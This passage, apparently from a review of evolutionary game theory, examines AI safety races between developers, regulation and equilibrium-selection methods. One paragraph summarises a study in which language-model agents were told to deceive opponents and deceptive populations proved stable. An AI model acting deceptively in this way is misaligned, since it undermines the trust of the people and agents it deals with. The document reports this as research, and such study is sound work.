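| 0.4 | Unsafe | Unsafe work spreads, so leave the teams alone | Safety spreads, so encourage risk-taking |
| 0.55 | Safe | Unsafe work spreads, so promote safety | Safety spreads, so leave the teams alone |

Conditionally Safe does this well partly because of how the model assigns risk. Against an unsafe rival it is unsafe in every round but the first, yet its payoff includes no risk of a setback. If its payoff included that risk, its threshold would rise from 0.25 to 0.5, the point where safety becomes better for the teams, and there would be no reason to encourage risk-taking at 0.4. Monitoring can create a reason to encourage risk-taking again. If the regulator catches unsafe teams in 60 percent of rounds, Always Safe has the advantage at any risk, although unsafe teams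 would earn more at risks below about 0.22.

The advice for all three zones assumes that a regulator knows the risk. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) summarises follow-up work on how to regulate when the risk is unknown. Penalising all unsafe work helps in the dilemma zone but suppresses beneficial work in the innovation zone. The proposed alternative lets teams pledge to work safely and penalises only those that break a pledge. In the model, the behaviour that is best for the teams then becomes common in all three zones. Adding pledges to the strategy set therefore replaces advice that depends on the zone with a single policy.

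### Robustness checks and missing people

Han and colleagues tested their conclusions in several ways. They changed how strongly teams favour successful strategies when copying each other, let one team's setback hurt its rival too, extended the penalty for getting caught to several rounds, removed the Conditionally Safe strategy, and increased the number of teams.

Three of these checks could hardly have changed the result for short races. A safe team that loses to an unsafe one earns almost nothing, so a rival's setback can take almost nothing from it. The longer penalty removes only market benefits, which are tiny compared with the prize. Removing Conditionally Safe leaves Always Safe, which has the same payoffs.

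The number of teams in a race changes the second threshold but not the first. With N teams, the second threshold is 1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. At a speed of 1.5, it rises from 0.78 with two teams to 0.94 with five, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe team that takes the prize. Regulation therefore improves the outcome over a wider range of risks.

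All of the checks measured welfare as the average payoff of the racing teams, so they left out any harm a setback does to users, workers or anyone else outside the race. Suppose a setback also harms outsiders by k times what a safe team earns, on the same per-round scale. The first threshold then becomes (s − 1)/(s + k). With a speed s of 1.5 and k equal to 10, it falls from 33 percent to about 4 percent, and most of the innovation zone disappears. Counting the benefits to users of getting products sooner would raise the threshold. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han and colleagues acknowledge that existing models neglect users and the wider social context, and that most assume a winner-takes-all race, although open and proprietary AI systems may continue to coexist.

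### Testing the race on people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of the race online. Each participant ran a company and competed against one other participant. In every round, each chose between safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Two safe companies earned 1 point each in a round, and two unsafe ones earned 2 each. If only one was unsafe, it earned 2.4 and its rival 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine rounds.

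The company with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the points. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was a fixed cap times the share of rounds in which the company had been unsafe. For example, a winner that had been unsafe in three of nine rounds under a 60 percent cap faced a 20 percent risk. Losing companies faced no risk. Different groups played with caps of 10, 60 and 90 percent.

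The researchers preregistered two main predictions. They expected participants to choose safe development more often under the 90 percent cap than under the 60 percent cap, and participants' general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe choices. Neither prediction held. The main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions, from the second round on. Participants chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time under both caps.

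The researchers added the 10 percent cap after seeing that behaviour differed from the model's predictions. In the 10 percent group, 64 percent of choices were unsafe, a difference that just reached statistical significance. But the researchers recruited the groups months apart, and the 10 percent group was 69 percent South African, compared with only 23 percent for the 60 percent group. The cap has no significant effect in regressions that control for nationality and other characteristics.

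The study's main conclusions come from exploratory analyses of the same data. The clearest pattern is that participants were more likely to make an unsafe choice if their rival had made one in the previous round. The odds were about 2.4 times as high in the simplest regression that includes earlier moves. Part of this effect may come from pairs in which both participants were already inclined to play unsafe. In the preregistered type of regression, which gives each pair its own general level of unsafe play, the effect is smaller and narrowly misses statistical significance.

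The evidence for the effect in the study's title is weaker. Companies further behind were significantly more likely to be unsafe in only one of the four main regressions that include race position. In that regression, the effect applies when both companies had just been safe, and the estimate has the opposite sign after a participant's own unsafe move. A new experiment with this prediction registered in advance would be a fairer test.

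### A strategy that opens unsafe

Many participants chose unsafe development in the first round and then responded to their rival. None of the three original strategies does this, so Fernández Domingos and Han added one they call Conditionally Antisocial Safe, which starts with unsafe development and then copies the rival's previous move. They note that earlier race models often omitted this kind of behaviour.

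Against Always Safe, the new strategy is unsafe once and safe from then on, which leaves it half a step ahead. In a nine-round race with a cap of 60 percent, it wins 110.4 points with a setback risk below 7 percent, for an expected 103 points, compared with 59 each for two companies that are always safe. Even with a cap of 90 percent, the new strategy earns 99 against Always Safe, so Always Safe is no longer an equilibrium under any of the three caps.

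The table shows the equilibria in which both companies use the same strategy. The second column follows from the experiment's payoff rules, and the third gives the result that Fernández Domingos and Han report.

| Cap on risk | With the three original strategies | With all four |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe, Conditionally Antisocial Safe |
| 60% | Always Safe, Conditionally Safe, Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe, Conditionally Antisocial Safe |
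| 90% | Always Safe, Conditionally Safe | Conditionally Safe |

With a cap of 60 percent, the extra strategy removes both safe equilibria. Two companies that open unsafe and copy each other are unsafe in every round, just as two Always Unsafe companies would be. A regulator who relied on the original list of strategies might try to coordinate companies on safety and then stop intervening, but with the extra strategy available, that coordination would not last. But against a Conditionally Safe rival, the new strategy earns about 61 points on average, only 2 more than a second Conditionally Safe company would.

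The researchers also simulated a population that copies successful strategies. In their reference case, where payoffs strongly influence copying, Always Unsafe dominates when the cap is below about 20 percent, Conditionally Antisocial Safe between 20 and 60 percent, and Conditionally Safe above that. The predicted share of unsafe choices is very high at a cap of 60 percent and close to zero at 90 percent, but the participants' share was 56 percent at both. To fit the participants' behaviour better, the researchers had to make copying much less sensitive to payoffs and make random changes of strategy more common. With those changes, no strategy clearly dominates. The dominance of Conditionally Antisocial Safe at intermediate risk therefore depends on the reference case, and the experiment does not confirm it.

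The original race model has a similar gap, because its advice that the compliance zone needs no regulation depends on leaving out teams that cut corners briefly. Suppose a team is unsafe for the first two rounds of a 100-round race and safe from then on. It finishes one round ahead of a team that is always safe and takes the whole prize while running about 2 percent of the full risk. At a speed of 1.5 and a full risk of 0.9, well inside the compliance zone, it earns 0.99, while a safe team in its place would earn 0.5. Conditionally Safe teams could retaliate and catch up. But they earn the same as Always Safe teams when everyone is safe, so their share can drift down by chance, just as Tit for Tat's could in the previous section.

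### From penalties to competitive pressure

The original model implies that regulators should consider the risk and speed of unsafe work, and restrain such work when the race is in the dilemma zone. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend reducing competitive pressure instead of focusing only on individual risk. They suggest transparency, coordination, monitoring and credible commitments to safety, so that a company has less reason to match a rival's unsafe choices.

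This shift comes from the participants' behaviour more than from the four-strategy model. In the model, raising the cap on the private penalty from 60 to 90 percent replaces unsafe equilibria with a safe one, but the participants didn't respond to the same change. This gives some reason to doubt penalties. However, every pair competed for the same prize under the same rules, a limitation the researchers acknowledge, so the experiment gives no direct evidence that less competition would have made people act more safely.

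The payoff rules do show how a less competitive prize might help. Suppose the two companies divided the 100 points in proportion to their steps. In a nine-round race with a cap of 60 percent, a company facing an always-safe rival would earn 59 points by staying safe, about 58 with one unsafe round, 56 with two and 33 with nine, so cutting corners would no longer raise its score. With a cap of 10 percent it still would, because nine unsafe rounds would earn 73 points.

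Testing only a short list of strategies can lead a regulator to approve a flawed rule. Suppose the rule instead counted a lead of half a step as a tie. A company that opened unsafe against an always-safe rival would then earn about 56 points under the 60 percent cap, and Always Safe would be an equilibrium among the four strategies. But a company that was unsafe for two rounds would lead by a full step, win the whole prize and earn about 97.

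### Users who trust or check

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) includes users, whom race models leave out. A user and a developer interact over ten rounds. The developer is either always safe or always unsafe, and checking what it does reduces the user's payoff. In this model, trust means checking less often.

Users have five strategies. Two are always adopting the AI system and never adopting it. A Tit for Tat user starts by adopting, checks every round whether the developer is safe, and stops adopting if it isn't. The other two strategies are versions of Tit for Tat with less checking. After three safe rounds in a row, a trusting user keeps adopting and checks only a quarter of the time. After three unsafe rounds in a row, a distrustful user stops adopting and checks only a quarter of the time.

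In one set of simulations, a developer earns 4 per round when a user adopts its system, safety costs 0.5 and the penalty for unsafe work is 0.1. With users who always adopt, an unsafe developer earns 3.9 per round and a safe one 3.5. With users who check at the start, an unsafe developer sells only in the first round and averages 0.39. Safe developers therefore earn more than unsafe ones once about 11 percent of users check. But when every developer is safe, users who always adopt get the same benefit without the cost of checking. Other users copy them, and the share who check can fall below 11 percent, which makes unsafe development more profitable again.

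Depending on the conditions, three long-run outcomes can be stable:

- Developers are safe and users adopt widely. This is stable when the penalty for unsafe work exceeds the cost of safety.
- Developers are unsafe and users adopt anyway. This is stable when unsafe AI still benefits users and the penalty is below the cost of safety.
- Developers are unsafe and nobody adopts. This is stable whenever unsafe AI harms users, however large the penalty. A developer without customers pays no penalty and gains nothing from spending money on safety.

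A strong penalty may not be enough to bring users back to a market they have already abandoned. Bashir and colleagues recommend penalties above the cost of safety, together with transparency and accessible audits that make checking easy.

This advice holds up well when the list of user strategies changes. Adding the two relaxed strategies left the same three outcomes and raised adoption at every checking cost tested. How low the checking cost must be is less certain, because it depends on how users and developers learn. With the low penalty of 0.1 and large populations in which agents copy successful strategies, developers became safe at low checking costs, cycled between safe and unsafe at a cost of 0.5, and ended up mostly unsafe at a cost of 1. When agents learned by trial and error instead, unsafe developers took over only at a cost of 2. With more experimentation, 56 percent of developers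 were still safe at that cost, while with faster learning and little experimentation, all of them were unsafe at 1.

The list of developer strategies is shorter, and it leaves out a developer that earns trust and then cheats. Under the payoffs above, such a developer would gain 0.4 from one unsafe round. If the user noticed and refused to adopt in the next round, the developer would lose about 4. Cheating would benefit the developer only if users checked less than about one round in ten. The model's trusting users check a quarter of the time, which is enough to deter cheating. But the model fixes that rate, and users who could choose their own rate would have an incentive to check less whenever developers seemed safe.

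### Races on networks

In the original race, any team can compete with any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) placed the teams on networks, so that each competes with and copies only its neighbours. It kept just two strategies, Always Safe and Always Unsafe. On a grid where every team has four or eight neighbours, the results barely changed. They changed much more on scale-free networks, in which a few teams have very many connections and most have few. On these networks, unsafe work became rarer in the dilemma zone of short races, which reduced the need for regulation.

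A team's success in these simulations is the sum of its payoffs from all its races. Suppose the speed is 1.5, the risk is 0.5 and a hub has 50 neighbours. An unsafe hub earns 37.5 while its neighbours are safe, but its total falls to about 19 once they copy it. A safe hub whose neighbours copy it earns 25. Safe hubs can therefore remain successful enough for others to keep imitating them. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each team's total by its number of neighbours, the results were nearly the same as on a grid.

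Adding up the payoffs suits companies that compete in many separate markets, where each race has its own prize. The version with N teams is more appropriate for a race for one overall prize, and in that version extra rivals make regulation necessary over a wider range of risks. More competitors can therefore strengthen or weaken the case for regulation, depending on whether they are after the same prize.

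A narrower policy is to regulate only the network's hubs. Cimpeanu and colleagues tested this by making the most connected teams permanently safe. In short races, a few of these teams led many others to safety when that was better for the teams, but did much less to discourage unsafe work when it was the better choice. In long races, making only the largest hub safe, 0.1 percent of the population, made everyone safe in most simulations, even when the teams would have earned more by being unsafe. The researchers recommend regulating a few highly connected developers even when the network and the length of the race are uncertain. The long-race results weaken that recommendation by the model's own measure of welfare, because a regulator who mistook a long race for a short one could make the teams worse off by regulating a single developer.

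## Choosing among several equilibria

A game can have more than one Nash equilibrium, and the best policy may depend on which one occurs. If the firms in a model could settle on either safe or unsafe work, a regulator can't tell from the model alone which would happen without regulation, and so has no baseline for comparison. Analysts use a rule, called equilibrium selection, to pick one equilibrium as the prediction. Researchers have proposed several such rules, and they lead to conflicting advice even in a race between two teams.

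### One race, four recommendations

The short race between two AI developers has several equilibria once the risk of a setback is high enough. This section uses the first section's example, with a prize of 10 per round and a speed of 1.5, and sets the risk at 0.7. The payoffs come from Han and colleagues, but of the results calculated from those payoffs below, only the threshold of 0.78 appears in the original study.

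| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 5, 5 | 0, 4.5 |
| **Unsafe** | 4.5, 0 | 2.25, 2.25 |

A safe team gets nothing against an unsafe one, so unsafe work is the best response to unsafe work at any risk p below 1. Two unsafe teams are therefore always in equilibrium. Two safe teams are also in equilibrium when 5 is at least 15(1 − p), which means a risk of at least 0.667. (There is then a third equilibrium, in which each team chooses safety with a certain probability, 0.82 at this risk. Copying moves a population away from it.)

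Payoff dominance selects the equilibrium in which every agent earns more than in the other. In the race, that is mutual safety whenever mutual safety is an equilibrium. Risk dominance selects the strategy that pays more against an opponent equally likely to play either one. Safety is risk-dominant when 5 + 0 > 15(1 − p) + 7.5(1 − p), or p > 0.778. An analyst can also plan for the worst equilibrium, but can then never rely on agents choosing safety.

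| Risk | Equilibria | Payoff dominance | Risk dominance | Worst equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 0.7 | Safe, unsafe | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 0.8 | Safe, unsafe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |

At a risk of 0.7, suppose all teams in a large population are unsafe and earn 2.25 each. A regulator could impose a standing penalty on unsafe work. It could also organise a one-off switch, in which enough teams become safe together for copying to bring in the rest (about 82 percent, as in the first section), and then withdraw. Either policy would raise everyone's payoff to 5, so on paper they solve the problem equally well. Which one a regulator needs depends on the selection rule:

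| Selection rule | Advice at a risk of 0.7 |
|---|---|
| Payoff dominance | Do nothing, because the teams will choose safety |
| Wherever copying leads from the current state | Organise a one-off switch |
| Risk dominance | Impose a standing penalty of at least 0.875 per round |
| Worst equilibrium | Impose a standing penalty of at least 2.25 per round |

The penalties are expected amounts, which already allow for teams that escape detection. At a penalty of 0.875, a team does equally well by working safely or unsafely if its rival is equally likely to do either. If the rival is unsafe, the penalty must reach 2.25 to remove the team's incentive to be unsafe too.

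These differences affect the original study's advice in two of its three zones. In the dilemma zone (risk from 0.33 to 0.78), unsafe work is the only equilibrium up to a risk of 0.67, so equilibrium selection matters only in the top quarter of the zone. In the compliance zone (risk above 0.78), unsafe work is still an equilibrium, so the advice that no regulation is needed depends entirely on equilibrium selection.

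### What payoff and risk dominance assume

Payoff dominance assumes that agents can count on each other to choose the better equilibrium. This is plausible if they can talk, make binding promises, or watch each other's work. Without any of these, a team in the race at a risk of 0.7 has reason to hesitate before choosing safety. Compared with working unsafely, working safely raises its payoff by 0.5 if its rival is also safe, but lowers its payoff by 2.25 if its rival is not.

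Risk dominance accounts for this danger, but it assumes that each side considers the other's two strategies equally likely. That is reasonable for strangers, though developers with a public safety record have better information about each other. A team that believes its rival is 90% likely to work safely expects a payoff of 4.5 from working safely and about 4.3 from working unsafely, so it should choose safety even though unsafe work is risk-dominant.

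The test is also harder to apply to larger games. With five teams, mutual safety is an equilibrium only above a risk of 0.87, and the corresponding condition in Han and colleagues' model selects it only above 0.94. With more than two strategies, an analyst must compare them in pairs, and the comparisons may not produce a single winner.

### Basins of attraction

A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a process ends up at a given equilibrium. In the race at a risk of 0.7, the 82 percent threshold separates the two basins. With two strategies, the risk-dominant equilibrium always has the larger basin.

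Some researchers measure a strategy's strength by the size of its basin of attraction, as Wellman and colleagues describe in their survey. This treats every starting mix of strategies as equally likely. When a policy will apply to existing firms, researchers could try to measure the actual starting mix. If 90 percent of developers already worked safely, the small size of the safe basin would matter little.

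*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) gives an example with language models. The agents wrote programs that could read an opponent's code before playing. One type of agent was told to maximise its payoff, another to do so without deception or exploitation, and a third to deceive where that helped. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner estimated the average payoff of each type against each other type and put the results into the replicator equation.

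In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive population were both stable. Whether deceptive agents would drive out cooperative ones therefore depends on how common each type is at the start. In a second game, in which agents collect coins on a grid, every starting mix of the three types ended with pure payoff maximisers, so policy advice based on that game does not need a rule for choosing among equilibria.

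### Stochastic stability

In the early 1990s, economists found a way to make a single long-run prediction without knowing the starting point. They added mutations and calculated where the population would spend its time as the mutations became very rare. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the population still spends a substantial share of its time there in that limit.

The calculation compares how many agents must mutate at once for the population to leave each equilibrium. If each agent mutates with a small probability ε, the chance that k agents mutate at once is roughly proportional to εᵏ. In a race with 100 teams and a risk of 0.7, leaving the safe equilibrium takes about 18 simultaneous mutations and leaving the unsafe one takes about 82. As ε shrinks, escapes from the unsafe equilibrium become far rarer than escapes from the safe one, so the population spends almost all its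 time unsafe.

For two-strategy games of this kind, Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) proved that the selected equilibrium is the risk-dominant one if the population is large. Their result justifies risk dominance without requiring each agent to assume that the other is equally likely to choose either strategy. Young (1993) used the same approach.

Its weakness for policy is that the long run can be too long to matter. If each of the 100 teams mutates with probability 0.01 per round, the average wait for 18 teams to mutate in the same round exceeds 10¹⁶ rounds. The model predicts unsafe work in the long run, but a one-off switch to safety would in practice be permanent.

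The wait is much shorter in Han and colleagues' model, because copying mistakes can spread a single unsafe newcomer's strategy past the 18-team threshold. At their selection strength of 0.1, with a prize worth 100 per round, about one newcomer in 700 succeeds. If one team a year changed its strategy at random, safety would last about 700 years on average. It would last about 60 years if selection were ten times weaker, and longer than the age of the universe if it were ten times stronger.

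The number of teams matters even more. With ten teams instead of 100, and still one random change a year, safety would last about three years. A team that becomes unsafe on its own earns 45 per round, less than the 50 it earned while safe but more than the 44.4 its rivals average, because each rival meets an unsafe opponent in one match out of nine. Teams that copy the highest earner will therefore become unsafe too, although each would earn more by staying safe. The number of frontier AI companies is closer to ten than to 100, so if they imitate one another in this way, a one-off switch would be a poor substitute for a standing rule.

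### When mutation rates vary

The 1993 models assume that agents are equally likely to mutate in every state of the population. *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996) proves that the models' unique prediction depends on this assumption. For any long-run outcome that is possible without mutations, including any strict equilibrium (one where each agent would lose by switching), there are small mutation rates, varying with the state, that make the population spend nearly all its time there.

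In one example, two agents earn 8 each if both play the first strategy and 6 each if both play the second. If they differ, the agent playing the first strategy gets 0 and the other gets 4. Everyone playing the first strategy is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, and everyone playing the second is the risk-dominant one. For the population to leave the payoff-dominant equilibrium, 40 percent of agents must mutate, compared with 60 percent for the risk-dominant one.

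When mutation rates are equal, the second equilibrium is selected. Suppose instead that the mutation rate is εᵃ in the first equilibrium's basin and ε in the second's. In a population of N agents, the chance of leaving the first equilibrium is then proportional to ε^(0.4aN), and the chance of leaving the second to ε^(0.6N). The first equilibrium is therefore harder to leave when a exceeds 0.6/0.4 = 1.5.

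The safe equilibrium in the race has a much smaller basin, so selecting it requires a larger difference in mutation rates. At a risk of 0.7, *a* would have to exceed 4.5. If one team in ten mutated per round in the unsafe basin, fewer than one in 30,000 could mutate in the safe basin. Making mutations rarer there by a fixed factor, such as ten or a hundred, would not change which equilibrium is selected in the limit, as Bergin and Lipman point out for their own model. Their theorem therefore proves that selection can go either way, but not that a reversal is likely in a particular case.

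Which equilibrium is more likely depends on why agents mutate. Bergin and Lipman argue that agents who are doing well have less reason to experiment. In the race, this would protect the safe equilibrium, since safe teams earn 5 and unsafe ones 2.25. Eric van Damme and Jörgen Weibull answered in 1998 with a model in which agents can make mistakes less likely through effort, and put in more effort when they would lose more from a mistake. An agent loses 0.5 by departing from the safe equilibrium and 2.25 by departing from the unsafe one, so mistakes would be rarer among unsafe teams and the risk-dominant, unsafe equilibrium would still be favored. Kolstad, in *Evolution with endogenous mutations*, attributes their result to the assumption that agents consider payoff losses when choosing how often to mutate, not to the effort needed to avoid mistakes. The disagreement is about how companies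 behave, and records of when they change their safety practices would help to settle it.

One defence of risk dominance avoids this question. *Contagion and State Dependent Mutations*, by Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi, studies agents who interact only with their neighbours. It finds that, for any given pattern of mutation rates, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the only one selected once the population is large enough. This result could apply to a market with thousands of small AI users, but it offers less reassurance about a race among a few developers.

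### α-Rank

Simulations often involve too many strategies for anyone to compare basins by hand. Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, automated the comparison with a method for ranking AI agents from the results of their games. Researchers still use it, as in *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025). It works in four steps:

1. Build a table of payoffs for every combination of strategies, from records or simulations.
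2. Imagine a population for each player in the game, with everyone in a population using the same strategy. Let one member of one population try another strategy, and calculate the probability that it takes over. If the new strategy earns Δ more than the old one, the population has m members and α is the strength of selection, this probability is (1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔ)). It is 1/m if the two earn the same.
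3. Use these probabilities to work out the share of time that the populations spend in each combination of strategies over the very long run.
4. Rank the combinations, or the strategies when there is only one population, by their shares. Repeat with larger values of α until the ranking stops changing.

The method always gives a unique ranking, which Omidshafiei and colleagues present as an advantage over Nash equilibrium. But the ranking is unique because the method treats all random mutations as equally likely, as the 1993 models do, so Bergin and Lipman's objection applies here too.

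In the race at a risk of 0.7, α-Rank with two populations of 50 ranks mutual unsafe work first. The populations spend about 2.4 times as long in that state as in mutual safety when α is 0.01, and about 5,300 times as long when α is 0.1. The ranking switches to mutual safety at a risk of 0.778, the same risk at which safety becomes risk dominant.

Omidshafiei and colleagues also describe a single-population version for symmetric games, in which both sides have the same strategies and payoffs. It compares only what two strategies earn against each other and ignores what each earns against itself. In the race, an unsafe team always earns more than the safe team it meets, so this version ranks unsafe work first at any risk below 1. At a risk of 0.9, the two versions therefore rank the strategies in opposite orders from the same payoff table. Ignoring self-play is harmless in chess, where two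 copies of a program split the points evenly, but in the race it leaves out the whole benefit of mutual safety.

The strength of selection, α, can also change the ranking. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs, Paper has a probability of 5/8 in the only Nash equilibrium. α-Rank gives each strategy a third of the time when α is very small, puts Paper ahead at intermediate values, and gives each a third again when α is large. Omidshafiei and colleagues treat the large-α result as the answer because it reflects the endless cycle in which each strategy can displace another. The ranking of 56 versions of the chess program AlphaZero, by contrast, hardly depended on α.

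Strong selection is a convenient assumption for ranking game-playing programs, but a forecast of what companies or people will do needs evidence on how closely they follow payoffs. In the race experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han got their best fit with a selection strength of 0.01 and a mutation rate of 0.05, compared with 2 and 0.02 in their reference case. Very strong selection also makes the ranking depend on which of two payoffs is larger, however small the gap, so a small error in estimating a payoff can change the ranking. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) gives an example in which α-Rank's rankings are sensitive to uncertainty about payoffs.

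### Duplicate strategies

Listing the same strategy twice adds no new behaviour to a model, but it can change which equilibrium is selected or which strategy ranks first. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, α-Rank has the population spend a third of its time on each strategy. If an exact copy of Rock is added and selection is strong, Paper's share rises to 40 percent, while Scissors and each copy of Rock get 20 percent. Paper now ranks first because it beats both copies of Rock, and either copy can replace a population of Scissors, which therefore disappears twice as fast.

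Basins of attraction have the same weakness, because their sizes depend on which strategies are included. In a short race, two of Han and colleagues' three strategies, Always Safe and Conditionally Safe, are duplicates. At a risk of 0.7, safety wins from 18 percent of starting mixes with one safe strategy and one unsafe one. With both safe strategies included, it wins from 33 percent, if every mix of the three is equally likely. Han and colleagues' own method is barely affected. The extra safe strategy doubles the odds of finding the population safe, but at their selection strength this moves the threshold of 0.78 by less than 0.001. If selection were a hundred times weaker, the threshold would move by about 0.06.

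Rules that select an equilibrium by a mathematical property can fail in the same way. Maximum entropy selects the equilibrium that spreads probability most evenly over strategies. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other. Each gets 0 if both swerve and −12 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. When each strategy is listed once, the rule selects the equilibrium in which each driver goes straight with probability 1/12, so they crash once in 144 meetings on average. When "go straight" is listed twice, it selects an equilibrium in which one driver always goes straight and the other always swerves, so they never crash. A regulator would see a case for a right-of-way rule only in the first prediction.

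*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a clone-invariant method for rating strategies, meaning that adding a copy of a strategy leaves every rating unchanged. Earlier clone-invariant methods worked only in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss, but this one works with any number of players and any payoffs. In the method, a hypothetical coordinator recommends a combination of strategies drawn at random from a fixed distribution. The distribution is chosen so that players would lose the most by ignoring the coordinator and committing to a strategy of their own. A strategy's rating is the expected gain from committing to it, which is never above zero.

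This removes the effect of duplicates, but a policymaker still can't use it to predict which equilibrium to expect without a coordinator. In the race at a risk of 0.7, the coordinator would recommend safety to both teams 82 percent of the time and unsafe work to both otherwise, and the two strategies would get the same rating of −0.41.

A simpler remedy is to delete duplicate strategies before the analysis. *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (2022) notes that this is easy when the payoffs are exact, but warns that strategies with the same payoffs against a few opponents may differ once more opponents are added. For example, Tit for Tat and Always Cooperate earn the same payoffs until a defector is added. An analyst who had deleted Tit for Tat as a duplicate would then wrongly predict that cooperation collapses.

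### Reporting every equilibrium

The alternative to a selection rule is to report every equilibrium found and the range of outcomes under each policy. In the race at a risk of 0.7, suppose that enforcing any penalty costs each team 0.5 per round:

| Policy | Equilibria | Payoff per team |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Safe or unsafe | 5 or 2.25 |
| Expected penalty of 1 | Safe or unsafe | 4.5 or 0.75 |
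| Expected penalty of 2.5 | Safe | 4.5 |

An analyst who relied on risk dominance would recommend the smaller penalty, which is just enough to make safety risk-dominant. But if the teams remain unsafe anyway, they end up worse off than with no penalty, ignoring what the regulator does with the fines. The larger penalty guarantees 4.5, which is better than having no penalty if the chance that unregulated teams settle on unsafe work is above about 18 percent. Whether the chance is that high is a more useful question for a regulator than which selection rule is correct. A later section considers what to do when nobody can estimate it.

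Finding every equilibrium of a large game can take too much computation, so an analyst who reports a range usually can't be sure it is complete. A practical substitute is to run the simulation from many starting mixes of strategies and report all the outcomes, including cycles that never settle. The range may also be too wide to support any advice, as in repeated games, where the folk theorem allows almost any level of cooperation.

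Evidence can then narrow the range where a general rule cannot. For the race, the most useful facts would be how many developers work safely now and whether they copy their rivals or work out their own best response. With ten teams that copy each other, the safe equilibrium breaks down within a few years, but teams that work out their own best response would stay safe after a single rival cut corners on safety.

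## Errors in games estimated from simulation

The payoffs in the race models come from short formulas that anyone can recompute. A stock market or a supply chain rarely has such a formula, so researchers estimate its payoffs by simulation and analyse the resulting table as an empirical game. The table's equilibria can differ from those of the real situation for several reasons, and more computing removes only some of these reasons.

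### From simulator to equilibrium

The procedure has six steps, which the three-bidder auctions from the first section can illustrate.

1. Build a simulator that takes one strategy for each agent, plays out the interaction and returns each agent's payoff.
2. Choose the strategies. The bidders could offer 30, 50 or 70 percent of an item's added value.
3. Simulate the profiles, each of them many times, because luck affects the payoffs. In the auctions, the value that a bidder places on the items is random, and Wellman and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations.
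4. Average the payoffs for each profile and enter them in a table.
5. Search the table for equilibria, often by running the replicator equation from several starting mixes.
6. Check each candidate by deviation. Let one agent switch to every other strategy on the list while the rest stay put, simulate any of those profiles that are still missing, and see whether a switch pays.

An analyst compares policies by repeating the procedure under each one. Wellman and colleagues describe an early case from a competition in which programs ran computer manufacturers and bought far too many parts. Researchers estimated a separate game for each of several storage charges. Higher charges reduced the purchases, but no charge the researchers considered reasonable solved the problem.

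### Five sources of error

| Source of error | Example | Do more runs help? |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator differs from the world | Real traders pay fees that the simulator leaves out | No |
| Missing strategies | Nobody simulated an offer of 20 percent | No |
| Noisy payoffs | A strategy looks good because its users happened to value the items highly | Yes |
| Unsimulated profiles | Nobody tried two bidders at 30 percent and one at 70 | Only runs of the missing profiles |
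| Fewer players | A five-player table stands for 25 firms | Only with a larger table |

The procedure can't detect the first kind of error, because every step after the first takes the simulator as given. Evidence about that error has to come from outside the simulator, for example from records of a real market.

Wright (2016), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Validate Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, adds that the search in step 5 can miss equilibria even when the table is perfect. If the missed equilibria have different outcomes, the conclusions will be misleading no matter which rule the analyst uses to choose among the equilibria found.

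### From payoff errors to regret

Suppose that every payoff in the table is within e of its true value, meaning the average that the simulator would give after infinitely many runs. Let s be an equilibrium of the estimated game, and let s′ be the profile that results when one agent switches to another strategy on the list. If û is that agent's estimated payoff and u its true payoff, then

u(s′) ≤ û(s′) + e ≤ û(s) + e ≤ u(s) + 2e

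The first and last steps use the limit on the error. The middle step holds because s is an equilibrium of the estimated game, so switching doesn't raise the agent's payoff there. The agent's true gain from switching is therefore at most 2e, and so is the regret of s in the true game restricted to the same strategies. The proof also covers agents that choose among strategies at random, because their expected payoffs are weighted averages of table entries, so the error in those payoffs is also at most e.

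By the same argument in reverse, a true equilibrium has regret of at most 2e in the estimated game. An analyst who keeps every profile with estimated regret of up to 2e will therefore keep all the true equilibria. The analyst will usually keep some false ones too, but their true regret is at most 4e. In *Learning Simulation-Based Games from Data*, Areyan Viqueira, Greenwald and colleagues (2019) tested this method on a game with only one true equilibrium in single strategies. The method found it in all 200 trials, and false equilibria became rarer as the number of runs increased.

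A policy conclusion can be badly wrong even when regret is small. In the two-team race with a prize of 10 per round, a speed of 1.5 and a risk of 0.65, a safe team earns 5 against a safe rival and an unsafe team earns 5.25, so the only equilibrium is mutual unsafe work, at about 2.63 each. If a simulation estimates the first two payoffs as 5.15 and 5.10, each is off by at most 0.15, but mutual safety now looks like an equilibrium. Its true regret is 0.25, which is within the limit of 0.30. An analyst who relied on payoff dominance would predict that the teams earn about 5 each without regulation, nearly twice what they would earn in the true equilibrium.

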